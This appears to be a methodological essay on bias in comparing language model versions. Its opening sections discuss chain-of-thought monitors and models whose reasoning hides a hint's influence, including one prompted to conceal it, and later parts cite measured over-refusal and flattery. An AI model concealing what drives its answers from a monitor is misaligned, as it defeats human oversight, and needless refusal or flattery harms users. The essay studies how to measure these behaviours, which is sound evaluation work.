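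Young tested 12 models, including an older and a newer Qwen release, on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. The older model, QwQ-32B, changed its answer to the hinted one in 36.8% of runs and admitted the influence in 56.3% of those cases. For the newer Qwen3.5-27B, the figures were 44.6% and 68.3%. Young treats the higher admission rate as an improvement between generations. But multiplying the share of changed answers by the share not admitted suggests that unadmitted influence fell only from about 16% of runs to about 14%. This estimate is approximate because the admission rates leave out one kind of hint, although that kind rarely changed an answer.

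The mix of hints can also shift the overall admission rate. Qwen3.5-27B admitted the influence of a professor's opinion in 24.2% of cases and of a hint about the grading system in 96.4%. Suppose two versions both have roughly these rates, 24% and 96%. If the two hints each account for half of the first version's changed answers, its overall rate is 60%. If grading hints account for three quarters of the second's, its overall rate is 78%. The second version seems more open only because grading hints account for a larger share of its changed answers.

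Some tests, such as the one in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), first drop any question on which a hint has no measurable effect. Different questions then remain for each model, a problem raised in the LessWrong post *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability is still an open...*. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) avoided this problem when comparing models that run text through the same layers four, six or eight times. It kept only questions where the hint raised the model's success rate at all three settings. On logic questions, when the prompt told the smaller model to conceal the hint, a score for how well its reasoning revealed the hint's influence fell from 77.9% at four passes to 41.8% at eight. The questions were the same at each setting, so they can't explain the fall. The result may not hold for questions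 where the hint helped at only one or two settings.

### Bounds when the group is hidden

A model may change its answer for reasons other than the hint. Chua and Evans found that adding "Please answer this question:" to a prompt made models change between 1% and 4% of their answers. When responses vary from run to run, a model may also give the hinted answer by chance. An evaluator can estimate how many answers the hint caused, but not which ones.

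In the LessWrong post's example, a model chooses option B 30% of the time without a hint and 60% of the time with one. In 100 runs with the hint, about 60 answers will be B, and the hint must have caused at least 30 of them. If a monitor, a program that checks the reasoning for signs that the model used the hint, flags 36 of the 60, those 36 could include every answer the hint caused. But 30 of them could also be answers the model would have given anyway, in which case the monitor caught only 6 of the 30 that the hint caused. Its true detection rate could therefore be anywhere from 20% to 100%.

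Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, proved the general result. Let $s$ be the share of hinted answers that the monitor flags, and $R$ the smallest share that the hint could have caused. The detection rate $r$ among answers that the hint did cause then satisfies

$$\max\left(0, \frac{s+R-1}{R}\right) \le r \le \min\left(1, \frac{s}{R}\right)$$

In the example, $s$ is 0.6 and $R$ is 0.5. The upper limit matches the measure that Guan, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Monitoring Monitorability*, which gives the monitor the benefit of the doubt. The measure can be very generous when a hint has little effect. If the hint raises the rate of answer B only from 30% to 31%, a monitor that flags one in 31 of those answers gets a perfect score.

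The two limits can also lead to opposite conclusions about whether a model has improved. Fu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to describe the role of hints more clearly in its reasoning. On one set of logic questions, a score based on the upper limit rose by 12.45 points after training, while one based on the lower limit fell by 6.22. Both scores include the same penalty for false alarms, so the difference comes from not knowing which answers the hint caused.

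The same formula helps when two versions have served different users and the evaluator cannot build a cross-table. In the earlier example, the old version got 30% of questions wrong at first and the new version got 10% wrong. If the new version fails only where the old one would have failed too, a third of the old version's mistakes belong to the shared group, so $R$ is one third. The old version repeated half its mistakes, so $s$ is 0.5, and its repeat rate within the shared group could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. If the new version had got 25% wrong at first, $R$ would be five sixths and the range would narrow to between 40% and 60%. These bounds are most useful when the two versions fail about equally often, and they are wider without the assumption about where the new version fails.

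### When the conditional rate is the right one

A company that monitors a model's reasoning may need to know how often misleading hints will influence that model without the monitor noticing. For that purpose, the model's own influenced answers are the right group to examine, even if hints would have influenced another version on different questions.

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) report figures of this kind in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*. They trained models to reason in fewer words, then gave them medical questions with a misleading cue, such as a claim that most colleagues favoured a wrong answer. They looked at responses that gave the wrong answer suggested by the cue. The monitor judged from the reasoning that the original Qwen3-8B had ignored the cue in 6% of these responses, and that the version with the strictest length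 limit had ignored it in 40%.

The 40% miss rate matters to a company using the shorter-reasoning version. The comparison is weaker evidence of how the training changed the model's reasoning on any given question, because the two versions may have followed the cue on different questions. Lewis-Lim and colleagues also report how strongly each cue shifted the models' answers, which the company would need to estimate how many cases its monitor will miss. For example, a monitor that misses 40% of 50 influenced answers misses 20, fewer than the 30 it would miss at a 6% rate on 500.

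## What has statistics established about selecting and testing on the same signal?

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures brain activity at roughly 100,000 points, called voxels, and researchers usually closely examine only a small share of them. If they choose those voxels using the same measurements they then use to test a hypothesis, this is called double dipping. In 2009, Kriegeskorte and colleagues showed that it can produce an impressive finding from random numbers.

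### Reading minds in noise

Their demonstration used scans of volunteers who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The aim was to tell from activity in one part of the brain what category of object a person was seeing and which judgment they were making. The analysis first used all the scanning runs to select every voxel in that area whose activity differed between any two conditions at p < 0.001. A program then learned the typical pattern for each condition from the odd-numbered runs and was tested on the even-numbered ones. It was right more than 90% of the time about both the object and the judgment, compared with 50% for guessing.

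Kriegeskorte and colleagues then put random numbers through the same analysis and got equally good results. The even-numbered runs, meant to serve as a fresh test, had already been used to choose the voxels. A voxel was more likely to be included if its noise happened to follow the same pattern in both halves of the data.

When the voxels were chosen without the test runs, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the judgment also fell to chance, so double dipping had created that finding. Accuracy for the object category fell to about 75% but remained significant, so double dipping had exaggerated that result.

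An evaluator would make the same mistake if she ran two model versions ten times each, picked the prompts with the largest difference over all ten runs, and then used the last five of those runs to confirm the difference.

Careful statistics at the selection stage do not prevent the problem. In a second demonstration, Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in C and D. They located the region by looking for voxels more active in A than in D, with a strict correction for the number of voxels tested. They found the right region, but included some voxels at its edges only because noise had raised their activity in A. When they compared A with B inside the region, the difference was significant at the 5% level in 20 of 100 simulations, compared with about five expected from a sound test.

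Kriegeskorte and colleagues also checked every fMRI study that five leading journals published in 2008. Of the 134 papers, 57 (42%) contained at least one analysis that selected and tested on the same data, known as double dipping, and another 20 gave too little information to tell. The researchers did not conclude that the papers' main claims were wrong, because a main claim might not depend on the faulty analysis and they could not measure how large each distortion was. They did worry that double dipping makes papers easier to publish, because it makes results fit the hypothesis better.

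Under their recommended policy, researchers first consider whether they need to select anything, since they can often analyse every voxel and correct for the number of tests. For language models, that would mean reporting the result on every prompt. Researchers who do select should show that their criterion can't affect the result when there is no real effect. If they can't show this, they should select with one part of the data and test with another, such as odd and even scanning runs. In cross-validation, where each part of the data takes a turn as the test set, they have to repeat the selection each time. As a last resort, they can mark the affected results as circular in the text and figures.

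*Neuroplasticity in Post-Stroke Aphasia*, a later review of 86 imaging studies of people who lost language after a stroke, lists circularity among the most common major faults in analyses of selected brain regions. It cites eight papers that used one group of people to define a region and then compared that group with another. The group used to define the region corresponds to the model version used to define a category.

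Sometimes researchers no longer know whether they have double dipped. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings*, a research group's audit of its own field, describes people alternating for months between "preliminary" plots and "preliminary" tests until they forget which came first. An evaluator who rereads the same transcripts while revising her categories could easily lose track in the same way.

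### The dispute over "voodoo correlations"

A second critique in 2009 caused a bigger argument. Social neuroscientists had been reporting correlations above 0.8 between brain activity and personality. Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) questioned these figures in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*. An earlier version was titled "Voodoo Correlations in Social Neuroscience".

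They began with the reliability of the measurements. If a person's score changes from one test to the next, no other measure can predict it perfectly. The standard formula is

$$\text{expected correlation} = \text{true correlation} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_1 \times \text{reliability}_2}$$

For example, if the scan has a reliability of 0.7 and the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8, even a perfect underlying relationship would give an expected correlation of only about 0.75.

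Researchers told Vul and colleagues how they had obtained the correlations in 55 articles. Many had selected voxels that correlated strongly with the personality measure and then reported the correlation in those same voxels. According to Vul and colleagues, this method produced the vast majority of the implausibly high correlations in the sample.

Suppose a study measures 10,000 voxels in 16 volunteers, and none of the voxels is truly correlated with personality. With 16 people, a correlation has to be at least 0.74, in either direction, to reach p < 0.001. About ten voxels will pass by chance, and all of them will show a correlation of at least 0.74 because the threshold excluded anything smaller. The threshold also distorts real effects. If the true correlation in some voxel is 0.5, the study will either miss it or report it as 0.74 or more.

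In *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies”*, the methodologists Nichols and Poline (2009) called Vul et al.'s argument overstated and said its main points were already familiar to brain imaging researchers. They objected to the demand that authors retract or restate results, which they thought cast suspicion on sound methods for testing whether an effect exists. *Discussion of “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion”* (2009) describes the problem as a type of selection bias that is neither new nor unique to fMRI.

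These objections do not refute the central point about inflated correlations. A test that properly corrects for the number of voxels can be good evidence that a correlation exists, but the correlation measured in the voxels that passed is still too large. The dispute did not settle how much each published figure was inflated. Vul and colleagues urged the original researchers to find out by reanalysing their data with unbiased methods.

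### When selection is independent of the test

Both critiques rest on the independence condition that Kriegeskorte and colleagues set for harmless selection. Let $T$ be the test statistic, the number a test uses to decide whether a difference is significant. When there is no real effect, the condition requires that

$$\Pr(T \ge t \mid \text{selected}) = \Pr(T \ge t) \quad \text{for every } t$$

Knowing that a case was selected should give no information about the value of $T$. A test with a 5% false-positive rate will then keep that rate after selection.

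It can be hard to tell whether a criterion meets this condition. Suppose an evaluator selects prompts on which two versions have a high combined flattery score and then tests the difference between them. This seems fair, because the sum treats both versions alike. Kriegeskorte and colleagues warn that selecting on a sum can still bias a difference if there is more data for one condition than for the other. Write $e_A$ and $e_B$ for the independent random errors in the two scores. Then

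$$\text{Cov}(e_A + e_B,\; e_A - e_B) = \text{Var}(e_A) - \text{Var}(e_B)$$

The covariance is zero only if both scores are equally noisy. Suppose the evaluator has ten old runs of version A on each prompt but only one run of version B, and the versions have the same true flattery score on every prompt. The true scores vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the random error in a single run also has a standard deviation of 10 points. If the true scores and errors follow bell curves and she selects the fifth of prompts with the highest combined score, B will look about 5.6 points more flattering than A. This happens because B's single run is noisier than A's average, so its random error has more influence on which prompts are selected. With ten runs of each version, the expected difference would be zero.

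### Clusters that aren't there

Sorting a whole dataset into groups can break the same condition, even if the researcher throws nothing away. Take 100 numbers from a single bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and cut them at the median. The upper half will average about 0.8 and the lower half about −0.8, so the expected gap in a large sample is

$$2\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 1.6 \text{ standard deviations}$$

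The cut also makes each half less spread out than the whole, with a standard deviation of about 0.6. The gap between two halves of 50 numbers is therefore about 13 times its standard error, and an ordinary test would give overwhelming evidence of two different groups, even though the researcher made both by cutting one group in two.

Makin and Orban de Xivry describe a similar error with neurons. In their example, researchers find that a treatment has no overall effect on firing rates, so they split the neurons by their activity before the treatment. The neurons that started low then seem to speed up and the ones that started high seem to slow down, but regression to the mean would produce this pattern even if the treatment did nothing.

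Clustering programs make cuts like these automatically, often using hundreds of measurements at once. To look for cell types, biologists measure how active each gene is in thousands of cells, use a clustering program to group similar cells, and then test which genes differ between the groups. Chen and Witten (2022), in *Selective inference for k-means clustering*, note that Seurat, a leading program for this work, runs such tests but warns users to interpret the p-values with caution because the same genes were used to form the groups.

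Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, measured the error that comes from testing for differences between clusters on the same data used to form them. Hierarchical clustering starts with every observation in its own group and repeatedly merges the two most similar groups. When they applied it to 2,000 simulated datasets that contained only noise, an ordinary test produced far too many small p-values. They then divided 600 real immune cells, all memory T cells, into three clusters, and the ordinary test gave a p-value below $10^{-307}$ for every pair of clusters.

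Chen and Witten found the same problem with k-means. This method assigns each observation to the nearest of several centres, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the groups stop changing. When they used it to divide 1,000 memory T cells into five clusters, the ordinary test indicated that all five were distinct, even after correction for multiple comparisons. They also used it to divide 1,500 images of a handwritten zero into six clusters, and the test again gave tiny p-values for every pair.

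### A test that allows for the clustering

Gao and colleagues repaired the test by comparing the data only with datasets in which the program would have found these same two clusters. The ordinary test calculates how often two groups would be this far apart by chance if someone had fixed the groups in advance.

To find those datasets, they imagine sliding the two clusters closer together or further apart along the line between their centres, while everything else stays where it is. If the clusters come too close, the program no longer separates them in the same way. In one of their examples, the centres are 4 units apart, and the program would return the same clusters at any distance of 2.8 or more. Write $d$ for the observed distance, $s$ for the smallest distance that gives the same clusters, and $\Phi$ for the distance that chance would produce between two fixed groups with no real difference.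 When every distance above $s$ gives the same clusters, the corrected p-value is

$$p = \frac{\Pr(\Phi \ge d)}{\Pr(\Phi \ge s)}$$

Suppose a distance of at least $d$ has a probability of one in a million. That is the p-value from the ordinary test. But if the program could have returned these clusters only if they were at least $s$ apart, which has a probability of four in a million, the corrected p-value is 0.25. The clusters are far apart mainly because the program would not have formed them otherwise.

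For the 600 T cells, the corrected p-values were 0.20, 0.27 and 0.70, so there was no good evidence of separate types. Gao and colleagues then used 200 cells from each of three real types. The clusters matched the types almost exactly, and all three corrected p-values were below $10^{-27}$. Chen and Witten developed a similar test for k-means and found no significant differences among their five clusters of memory T cells.

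The correction makes real differences harder to detect. Gao and colleagues tested six pairs of clusters in measurements of 107 female penguins. The corrected test rightly found no difference between two clusters of the same species (p = 0.59, versus 0.004 from the ordinary test). But it also gave p-values of 0.07, 0.29 and 0.71 for three pairs that contained different species and looked well separated on a chart. In those cases $d$ was close to $s$, so the two probabilities were similar and their ratio was large.

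The basic version also assumes that the researcher knows how noisy the data are, which is rarely true. Gao and colleagues and Chen and Witten estimated the noise instead, and *Selective inference for clustering with unknown variance* (2023) and *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance* (2026) continue the work on this problem.

An evaluator who sorts transcripts by reading them can't easily use this method. It requires knowing exactly which other datasets would have produced the same groups, and she has no formula for how she would have sorted slightly different transcripts.

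### Why holding out half the data doesn't help

Finding clusters in one half of the observations and testing them in the other half still produced far too many false positives when Gao and colleagues and Chen and Witten tried it on simulated noise. Both teams clustered one half, gave each observation in the other half the label of its nearest neighbours in the first, and ran the ordinary test on the second half only.

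In the median example, suppose the researcher finds the median of the first 50 numbers, which will be close to zero, and uses it to divide 50 new numbers into high and low groups. The groups' averages again differ by about 1.6 standard deviations, because each new number's own value determined its group, even though the new numbers had no influence on the cutoff.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues' advice to divide the data works for brain scans because the odd and even runs measure the same voxels twice, so a researcher can choose a voxel using the odd runs and test it on the even runs. In clustering, researchers usually have only one measurement of each cell. Holding out half the cells gives them new cells but no second measurement to sort them by, although data thinning can sometimes split one measurement into two independent ones.

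An evaluator also has to choose between splitting prompts and splitting runs. Suppose she develops a definition of "flattering reply" on half her prompts, then uses it to select the prompts in the other half that drew flattering replies from the old model. The old model's flattery rate on the selected prompts is still 100% by construction. Splitting runs would avoid this, because she could select prompts using one run of the old model and measure its flattery rate on another.

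A difference between two groups of prompts on a second measurement does not show that there are two kinds of prompt. Suppose flattery scores vary smoothly across prompts, and two runs correlate at 0.5. If a researcher splits the prompts at the median of the first run, the two halves will differ by about 0.8 standard deviations on the second. That difference is real, but it would appear wherever scores vary smoothly and persist from run to run.

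### Defining a category and assigning its members

Creating a category therefore means defining it and then deciding which cases belong to it. The tested responses can influence either step, as these examples show.

| | Members assigned by reading the tested responses | Members assigned from the prompt alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Defined after reading the tested responses** | "Gushing replies", a label the evaluator invents while reading | "Medicines", a topic she notices because refusals cluster there |
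| **Defined beforehand** | "Flattering replies", under a rule written last year | "Relationships", from a fixed list of topics |

The definition of the "medicines" category is faulty because the evaluator chose it after seeing the results, but the assignment of prompts to it is sound. Suppose two versions refuse equally often on every topic, and the evaluator tests 20 topics at the 5% level. If the tests are independent, she has a 64% chance of finding at least one significant difference. If she finds one on medicines, she can check it by collecting new prompts about medicines and testing only those. The chance of a false positive in that test is 5%, because whether a prompt is about medicines doesn't depend on how the models answer it.

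New prompts would not fix the "flattering replies" category. Its definition is a year old and doesn't depend on the new data, but an evaluator still has to read a model's reply to decide whether a prompt belongs. She needs to assign prompts by something else, such as their topic or an earlier run. The "gushing replies" category has the same problem, and its definition also came from the data being tested, so she would need new data to check the definition as well as a different way to assign prompts.

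The "relationships" category avoids both faults.

### Traits discovered in model outputs

Some tools search language model outputs for differences that nobody specified in advance. These tools have to define their categories from the responses, so their results depend heavily on what they test afterwards and which data they test it on.

Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *VibeCheck*, built a tool that compares two models by their "vibes", meaning traits such as tone or formatting. GPT-4o reads pairs of answers to the same prompts, usually only 20 prompts per round, and suggests how they differ, such as on a scale from formal to friendly. Two other models then judge which answer in each pair scores higher on each trait, using a separate validation set. The tool drops traits on which the judges agree poorly or which barely separate the two models being compared. It then looks for more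 traits in the pairs whose answers it could not tell apart, usually for three rounds in all.

The validation filter is weak on its own. A trait passes with a separation score of at least 0.05, where 0 means no difference and 1 means one model always scores higher. On 100 prompts with no ties, a trait with no real difference would reach that score in one direction or the other about 62% of the time.

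Dunlap and colleagues guard against chance findings by measuring the tool's accuracy on held-out prompts, where traits that fit the first 20 prompts only by chance would not help. On real conversations with Llama-3-70b and GPT-4, the chosen traits predicted which model had written which answer 80% of the time and which answer the user preferred 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance for both.

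The judges read the held-out answers to decide which is friendlier. This isn't circular, because friendliness is the result being measured and the tool scores every held-out pair regardless of outcome.

Even so, the final list includes only traits that separate the two models well, so it is a poor guide to how different the models are overall. It can also miss important differences. When Dunlap and colleagues compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones, the tool found most of the differences that human annotators had reported in an earlier study, but it missed ChatGPT's tendency to make up facts.

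In the Anthropic blog post *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues searched for prompts, rather than traits, that reveal differences between models. They generated more than 300,000 scenarios that force a model to choose between two values, such as fairness to poor customers and a company's profits. They gave the scenarios to twelve models and scored each response from 0 to 6 by how strongly it favoured a value. They measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the twelve scores. In more than 70,000 scenarios, some models favoured a value that others opposed.

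The researchers then compared the models on the high-disagreement scenarios and found that Claude models refused up to seven times as often as others. If all twelve models behaved alike and were equally variable, each would be equally likely to give the unusual answer, so selecting for disagreement would not favour any one of them. A consistent pattern across thousands of scenarios is therefore unlikely to be an artifact of the selection.

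Selecting scenarios where models' scores vary widely can exaggerate the size of the difference between models. Scenarios that only some models refuse are likely to produce a wide spread of scores and be selected, while scenarios that all of them refuse are likely to be left out. Suppose one model refuses 140 of 1,000 requests and another refuses 80, including 60 that both refuse. The first refuses 1.75 times as often. If an evaluator keeps only the 100 requests on which they disagree, the first refuses 80 and the second refuses 20, so the first seems to refuse four times as often.

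Some of the disagreement may also be due to chance in a single response. A second round of responses to the chosen scenarios would show how much of it persists, but the post doesn't describe one. The sevenfold figure is best read as describing difficult, divisive requests.

Another finding by Zhang and colleagues is less vulnerable to the problem of selecting and testing on the same signal. They checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published rules for model behavior, and all five broke the rules together 5 to 13 times more often in high-disagreement scenarios. They selected scenarios by the spread of value scores across twelve models, but the test counted cases in which all five models broke a rule. Choosing scenarios with a wide spread does not automatically produce more of those cases, so this result is better evidence that the scenarios expose gaps or contradictions in the rules.

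## How large is the bias in measurements on language models?

The 71-point illusion in the earlier example came from invented failure rates. Several studies of real models report enough numbers to estimate how large the bias is.

### Sorting questions by the old version's score

The 2,000 questions in *Beyond the Mean* come from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, with 500 each in physics, law, psychology and economics. Overall accuracy rose only slightly, from 37.0% for Llama 3 to 38.6% for Llama 3.1. In the study, a question counts as reliably changed if its accuracy moved by more than 1.96 times the estimated noise in the difference. With ten answers per question, that means a move of at least 0.2.

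The study first dropped 1,048 questions that it judged unable to show a change because both versions' accuracy was exactly zero or one. It then grouped the remaining 952 by Llama 3's accuracy. These are the groups at the two ends:

| Llama 3's accuracy | Questions | Reliably improved | Reliably deteriorated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 to 0.2 | 454 | 163 | 0 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 187 | 0 | 105 |

An evaluator who saw only the first row would conclude that the update repaired over a third of Llama 3's weak spots and broke nothing, while one who saw only the second row would conclude that it ruined more than half of Llama 3's strengths.

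The zeros in the table are almost inevitable. A question that Llama 3 never answered correctly can't get worse, and one that it answered correctly once in ten tries can lose only 0.1, which is too little to count. In the bottom group, only a question at 0.2 could count as having deteriorated, and only by falling to zero. The same limits apply in reverse to improvements in the top group.

The rule for dropping questions also depends on the models' answers, and it inflates the percentages. Llama 3 got 906 questions wrong all ten times and 524 right all ten times. Of these 1,430 questions, the study dropped 1,048 and kept the 382 on which at least one of Llama 3.1's answers was different. So most of the questions that stayed at zero are missing from the bottom group. Llama 3 must have got at least 524 of the dropped questions wrong every time, because it got only 524 questions right every time.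 Putting those 524 back and counting them as unchanged would enlarge the bottom group to at least 978 questions, and the 163 improvements would be at most 17% of it instead of 36%.

### How much of it is noise?

Chance variation in the ten answers explains little of the movement at the extremes. Reliability, the expected correlation between two sets of ten answers from the same model, was about 0.97 for both Llama versions. In a second set of ten, a question's score would therefore move on average only about 3% of the way back towards the overall mean, so a score of zero would rise to about 0.01.

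A single stored answer is less stable. *Beyond the Mean* also reports the correlation between two single answers from the same model, which can be used with the variance formula from the earlier example to estimate the bias. If an evaluator collects the questions a model got wrong once and runs the same model on them again, the model's accuracy on those questions will be its overall accuracy multiplied by one minus the correlation.

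| Model | Overall accuracy | Correlation between two single answers | Accuracy on a rerun of its logged failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 37.0% | 0.780 | 8.1% |
| Llama 3.1 | 38.6% | 0.735 | 10.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 44.9% | 0.894 | 4.8% |
| Qwen 3 | 47.7% | 0.958 | 2.0% |

The last column shows how much an identical copy of each model would seem to improve on the original's failures. The improvement is much smaller than the 71 points in the invented example because these models mostly repeat their answers to exam questions, whereas the correlation in that example was only 0.21. But 8 points is still five times the real difference between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1.

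Noise matters more for questions of middling difficulty. The study applies one noise estimate to every question in a pair, and the many questions with no variation at all lower that estimate. Suppose both Llama versions have a 50% chance of answering some question correctly. The share of correct answers in two sets of ten will differ by 0.2 or more about half the time, and the study would then class the question as reliably changed. *Beyond the Mean* acknowledges the single estimate as a limitation, but reports even more change with separate estimates by difficulty.

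### Real differences between versions

Noise can have even less effect in the Qwen pair, yet the pattern is stronger. Overall accuracy rose by 2.8 points. Of the 273 remaining questions where Qwen 2.5 had low accuracy, 82.8% reliably improved. Of the 218 where it had high accuracy, 81.2% reliably changed, mostly for the worse. The median change in accuracy among reliably changed questions was 0.9, so typically one model was almost always right and the other almost always wrong.

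These changes are mostly real, so they belong to the second layer of bias, and running Qwen 2.5 again would not make them disappear.

Sorting by subject isn't circular, so it gives a fairer picture of the updates' effects. Llama 3.1 improved in economics, law and psychology but got worse in physics, where it had about two reliable improvements for every three deteriorations. Qwen 3 got worse in law and improved in the other three subjects.

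The study's totals for the Llama pair are inconsistent. In a table, 44.7% of the 952 questions (426) reliably changed, but the percentages in the text add up to 62.1% (591). The larger total doesn't fit the counts by old accuracy, because the top and bottom groups together contain 268 changes, which would leave 323 changes among the other 311 questions. The smaller total matches the study's rate for the full benchmark, 21.3% of 2,000 questions.

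The study's check against chance uses the larger counts, 321 improvements and 270 deteriorations. Both exceed 229, the 95th percentile when the study shuffled the version labels. The smaller total corresponds to about 220 improvements and 206 deteriorations, both below 229.

The check is also weak evidence that the changes aren't noise. The study describes its shuffles as "block-level", and the threshold of 229 is about what fair coin flips over 426 changed questions would give, so the study seems to have swapped each question's ten answers as a block. Such a swap can turn an improvement into a deterioration, but it can't make a changed question look unchanged. The check therefore tests whether improvements outnumber deteriorations, not whether the changes are larger than noise.

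### Fifty answers to every prompt

*What Aggregate Scores Miss* uses more data and a better test. It compares three OpenAI models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) on 900 items: 500 graduate-level knowledge questions, 100 olympiad mathematics problems and 300 instruction-following prompts. Each model answered each item 50 times, for a total of 135,000 responses.

To find tests that were neither too easy nor too hard for these models, the study tried 30 random items from each of eleven candidate benchmarks and chose the benchmarks on which enough items gave mixed results. It left the trial data out of the analysis. It drew the knowledge and mathematics items at random and used all the instruction-following prompts, so no item was selected based on how a model had answered it. The results still describe tests on which these models have room to change, and an easier workload would probably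 show less change.

All nine comparisons contain both gains and losses:

| Upgrade | Test | Average change (points) | Reliably improved | Reliably regressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
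| | Instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 to Sol | Knowledge | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| | Mathematics | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| | Instructions | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

An item counts as reliably changed if it passes a significance test corrected for the number of items and its success rate moves by at least 20 percentage points. The permutation test described earlier shuffles individual answers between the two versions, and in at least 95% of the shuffles no item met both conditions. The changes in the table are therefore unlikely to come from random variation in the models' answers.

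The test can't rule out other causes. The study ran the three models one after another between 30 July and 13 August 2026, so a change in OpenAI's service during those two weeks would look like a difference between versions. The scoring rules also affect the size of the differences. Nearly all of Sol's 3.9-point fall on instructions comes from exact formatting, and the fall is 0.04 points when the same responses are scored more loosely.

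### The same upgrade from both sides

The study also picked one response at random from each model for each item, which shows what an evaluator with only one stored response would have seen. On the instruction-following prompts, Sol passed 25 that GPT-5.5's response failed. GPT-5.5 fails about 35% of the time, so its single responses would have failed on a little over 100 of the 300 prompts. An evaluator who kept only those prompts would report that the failure rate fell from 100% to about 75%, although Sol's average score on the full set was 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5's.

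If she started with Sol's failures instead, she would have roughly 120 prompts. GPT-5.5 passed 47 of them, so it would seem to fail about 60% of the time and Sol 100%.

As with the invented models, the guaranteed 100% forces this change of sign, but the study's public data include every response needed for a reverse grouping check with fresh responses. An evaluator could take one of GPT-5.5's 50 responses to each prompt and keep the prompts where that response failed. She would then score GPT-5.5 on its other 49 responses and Sol on all 50 of its own. Repeating this with each of the 50 responses in turn and averaging the results would make the outcome less dependent on a single draw. She could then repeat the whole procedure with Sol as the defining model.

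Finally, she could compare the gap in each direction with the 3.9-point gap over all 300 prompts. The study does not report such a check.

Single responses are also a poor guide to which items have changed. Across the nine comparisons, the random draws produced 221 apparent repairs, in which the older model's response was wrong and the newer model's was right. Judged by all 50 responses, only 120 of those were on items that had reliably improved. Another 25 were on items where the two versions were practically equivalent, 10 were on items that had reliably regressed, and the rest were inconclusive.

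*Beyond the Mean* made a similar comparison for the Llama pair, using one response per question with random sampling turned off. The comparison missed 42% of the questions that had reliably changed. Of the 329 questions that seemed to change, 83 (25%) had not reliably changed. Those 83 are about 5% of all unchanged questions, so the abstract misstates the result when it says the comparison "falsely flagged 25% of unchanged items".

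*What Aggregate Scores Miss* sorts its knowledge questions by the difficulty labels that came with the benchmark. From GPT-5.4 to Sol, accuracy rose by 8.4 points on the easy questions, 2.7 on the middle ones and 0.1 on the hard ones. When the Llama and Qwen questions were sorted by the old version's accuracy, the gains were concentrated on the hardest ones. The models and tests also differ, so the contrast doesn't isolate the effect of sorting. But sorting by the old version's accuracy would have shown gains on the lowest-scoring questions after almost any update.

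### Filtering with one model

Phang and colleagues built their filtered test sets in 2021 using models that are tiny by current standards, but their experiments are useful because they changed only the model doing the filtering. They trained many weak classifiers on this adversary model's internal representation of each example, then removed an example as too easy if enough of the classifiers got it right.

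One of their datasets tests whether models can tell if one sentence follows from another. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full version. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%, which is not far above guessing. The scores then fell within such a narrow range that a handful of examples could change a model's rank.

Filtering also hurt tested models more when they shared a pretrained model with the adversary. Phang and colleagues trained each tested model separately from the adversary, but sometimes started both from the same pretrained model. Nearly all of those tested models fell several places in the ranking, except the weakest, which had no room to fall, and none rose. A new version built on the same base as the old one could therefore share some of the disadvantage that a failure set creates for the old version.

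*Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of expert-level questions released in January 2025, used a similar screen. It excluded questions that leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, could already answer. Both models scored below 10% at launch. The screening guaranteed them low scores, however well they could answer expert questions in general. Later models have scored several times higher, but part of that gap exists because the screening lowered the first scores.

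### Filtering with a panel

Filtering with several models can spread the bias more evenly among them. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, had professional linguists write sentences in 30 languages and asked models whether each contained an error. A sentence qualified only if at least two of five panel models misjudged it. For each language, Burkert and colleagues kept 100 of the hardest sentences that other linguists had approved, half with errors and half without.

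The scoring scale runs from −1 (every answer wrong) through 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). The best of 53 models reached only 0.36, and the median was −0.02. The lowest score was −0.34, which is much worse than guessing. The sentences were chosen for the test because of the panel's wrong answers, so a model that tends to agree with the panel can do this badly on a yes-or-no task.

Burkert and colleagues then checked how much the choice of panel had hurt each developer's models. For each panel model, they rescored every model on the sentences that qualified without a contribution from that panel model's family. The table shows how much that family gained relative to the other models.

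| Family | Panel model | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | +0.11 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3.1 | +0.07 |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 Fast | +0.07 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash | +0.02 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | −0.01 |

Part of the gain comes from models outside the panel. Two of these, the later Grok models 4.20 and 4.3, were also at a disadvantage. This matches what Phang and colleagues found among models with a shared base. More surprisingly, OpenAI's models as a whole gained nothing, even though GPT-4o had one of the lowest scores. Perhaps OpenAI's newer models no longer make the same mistakes.

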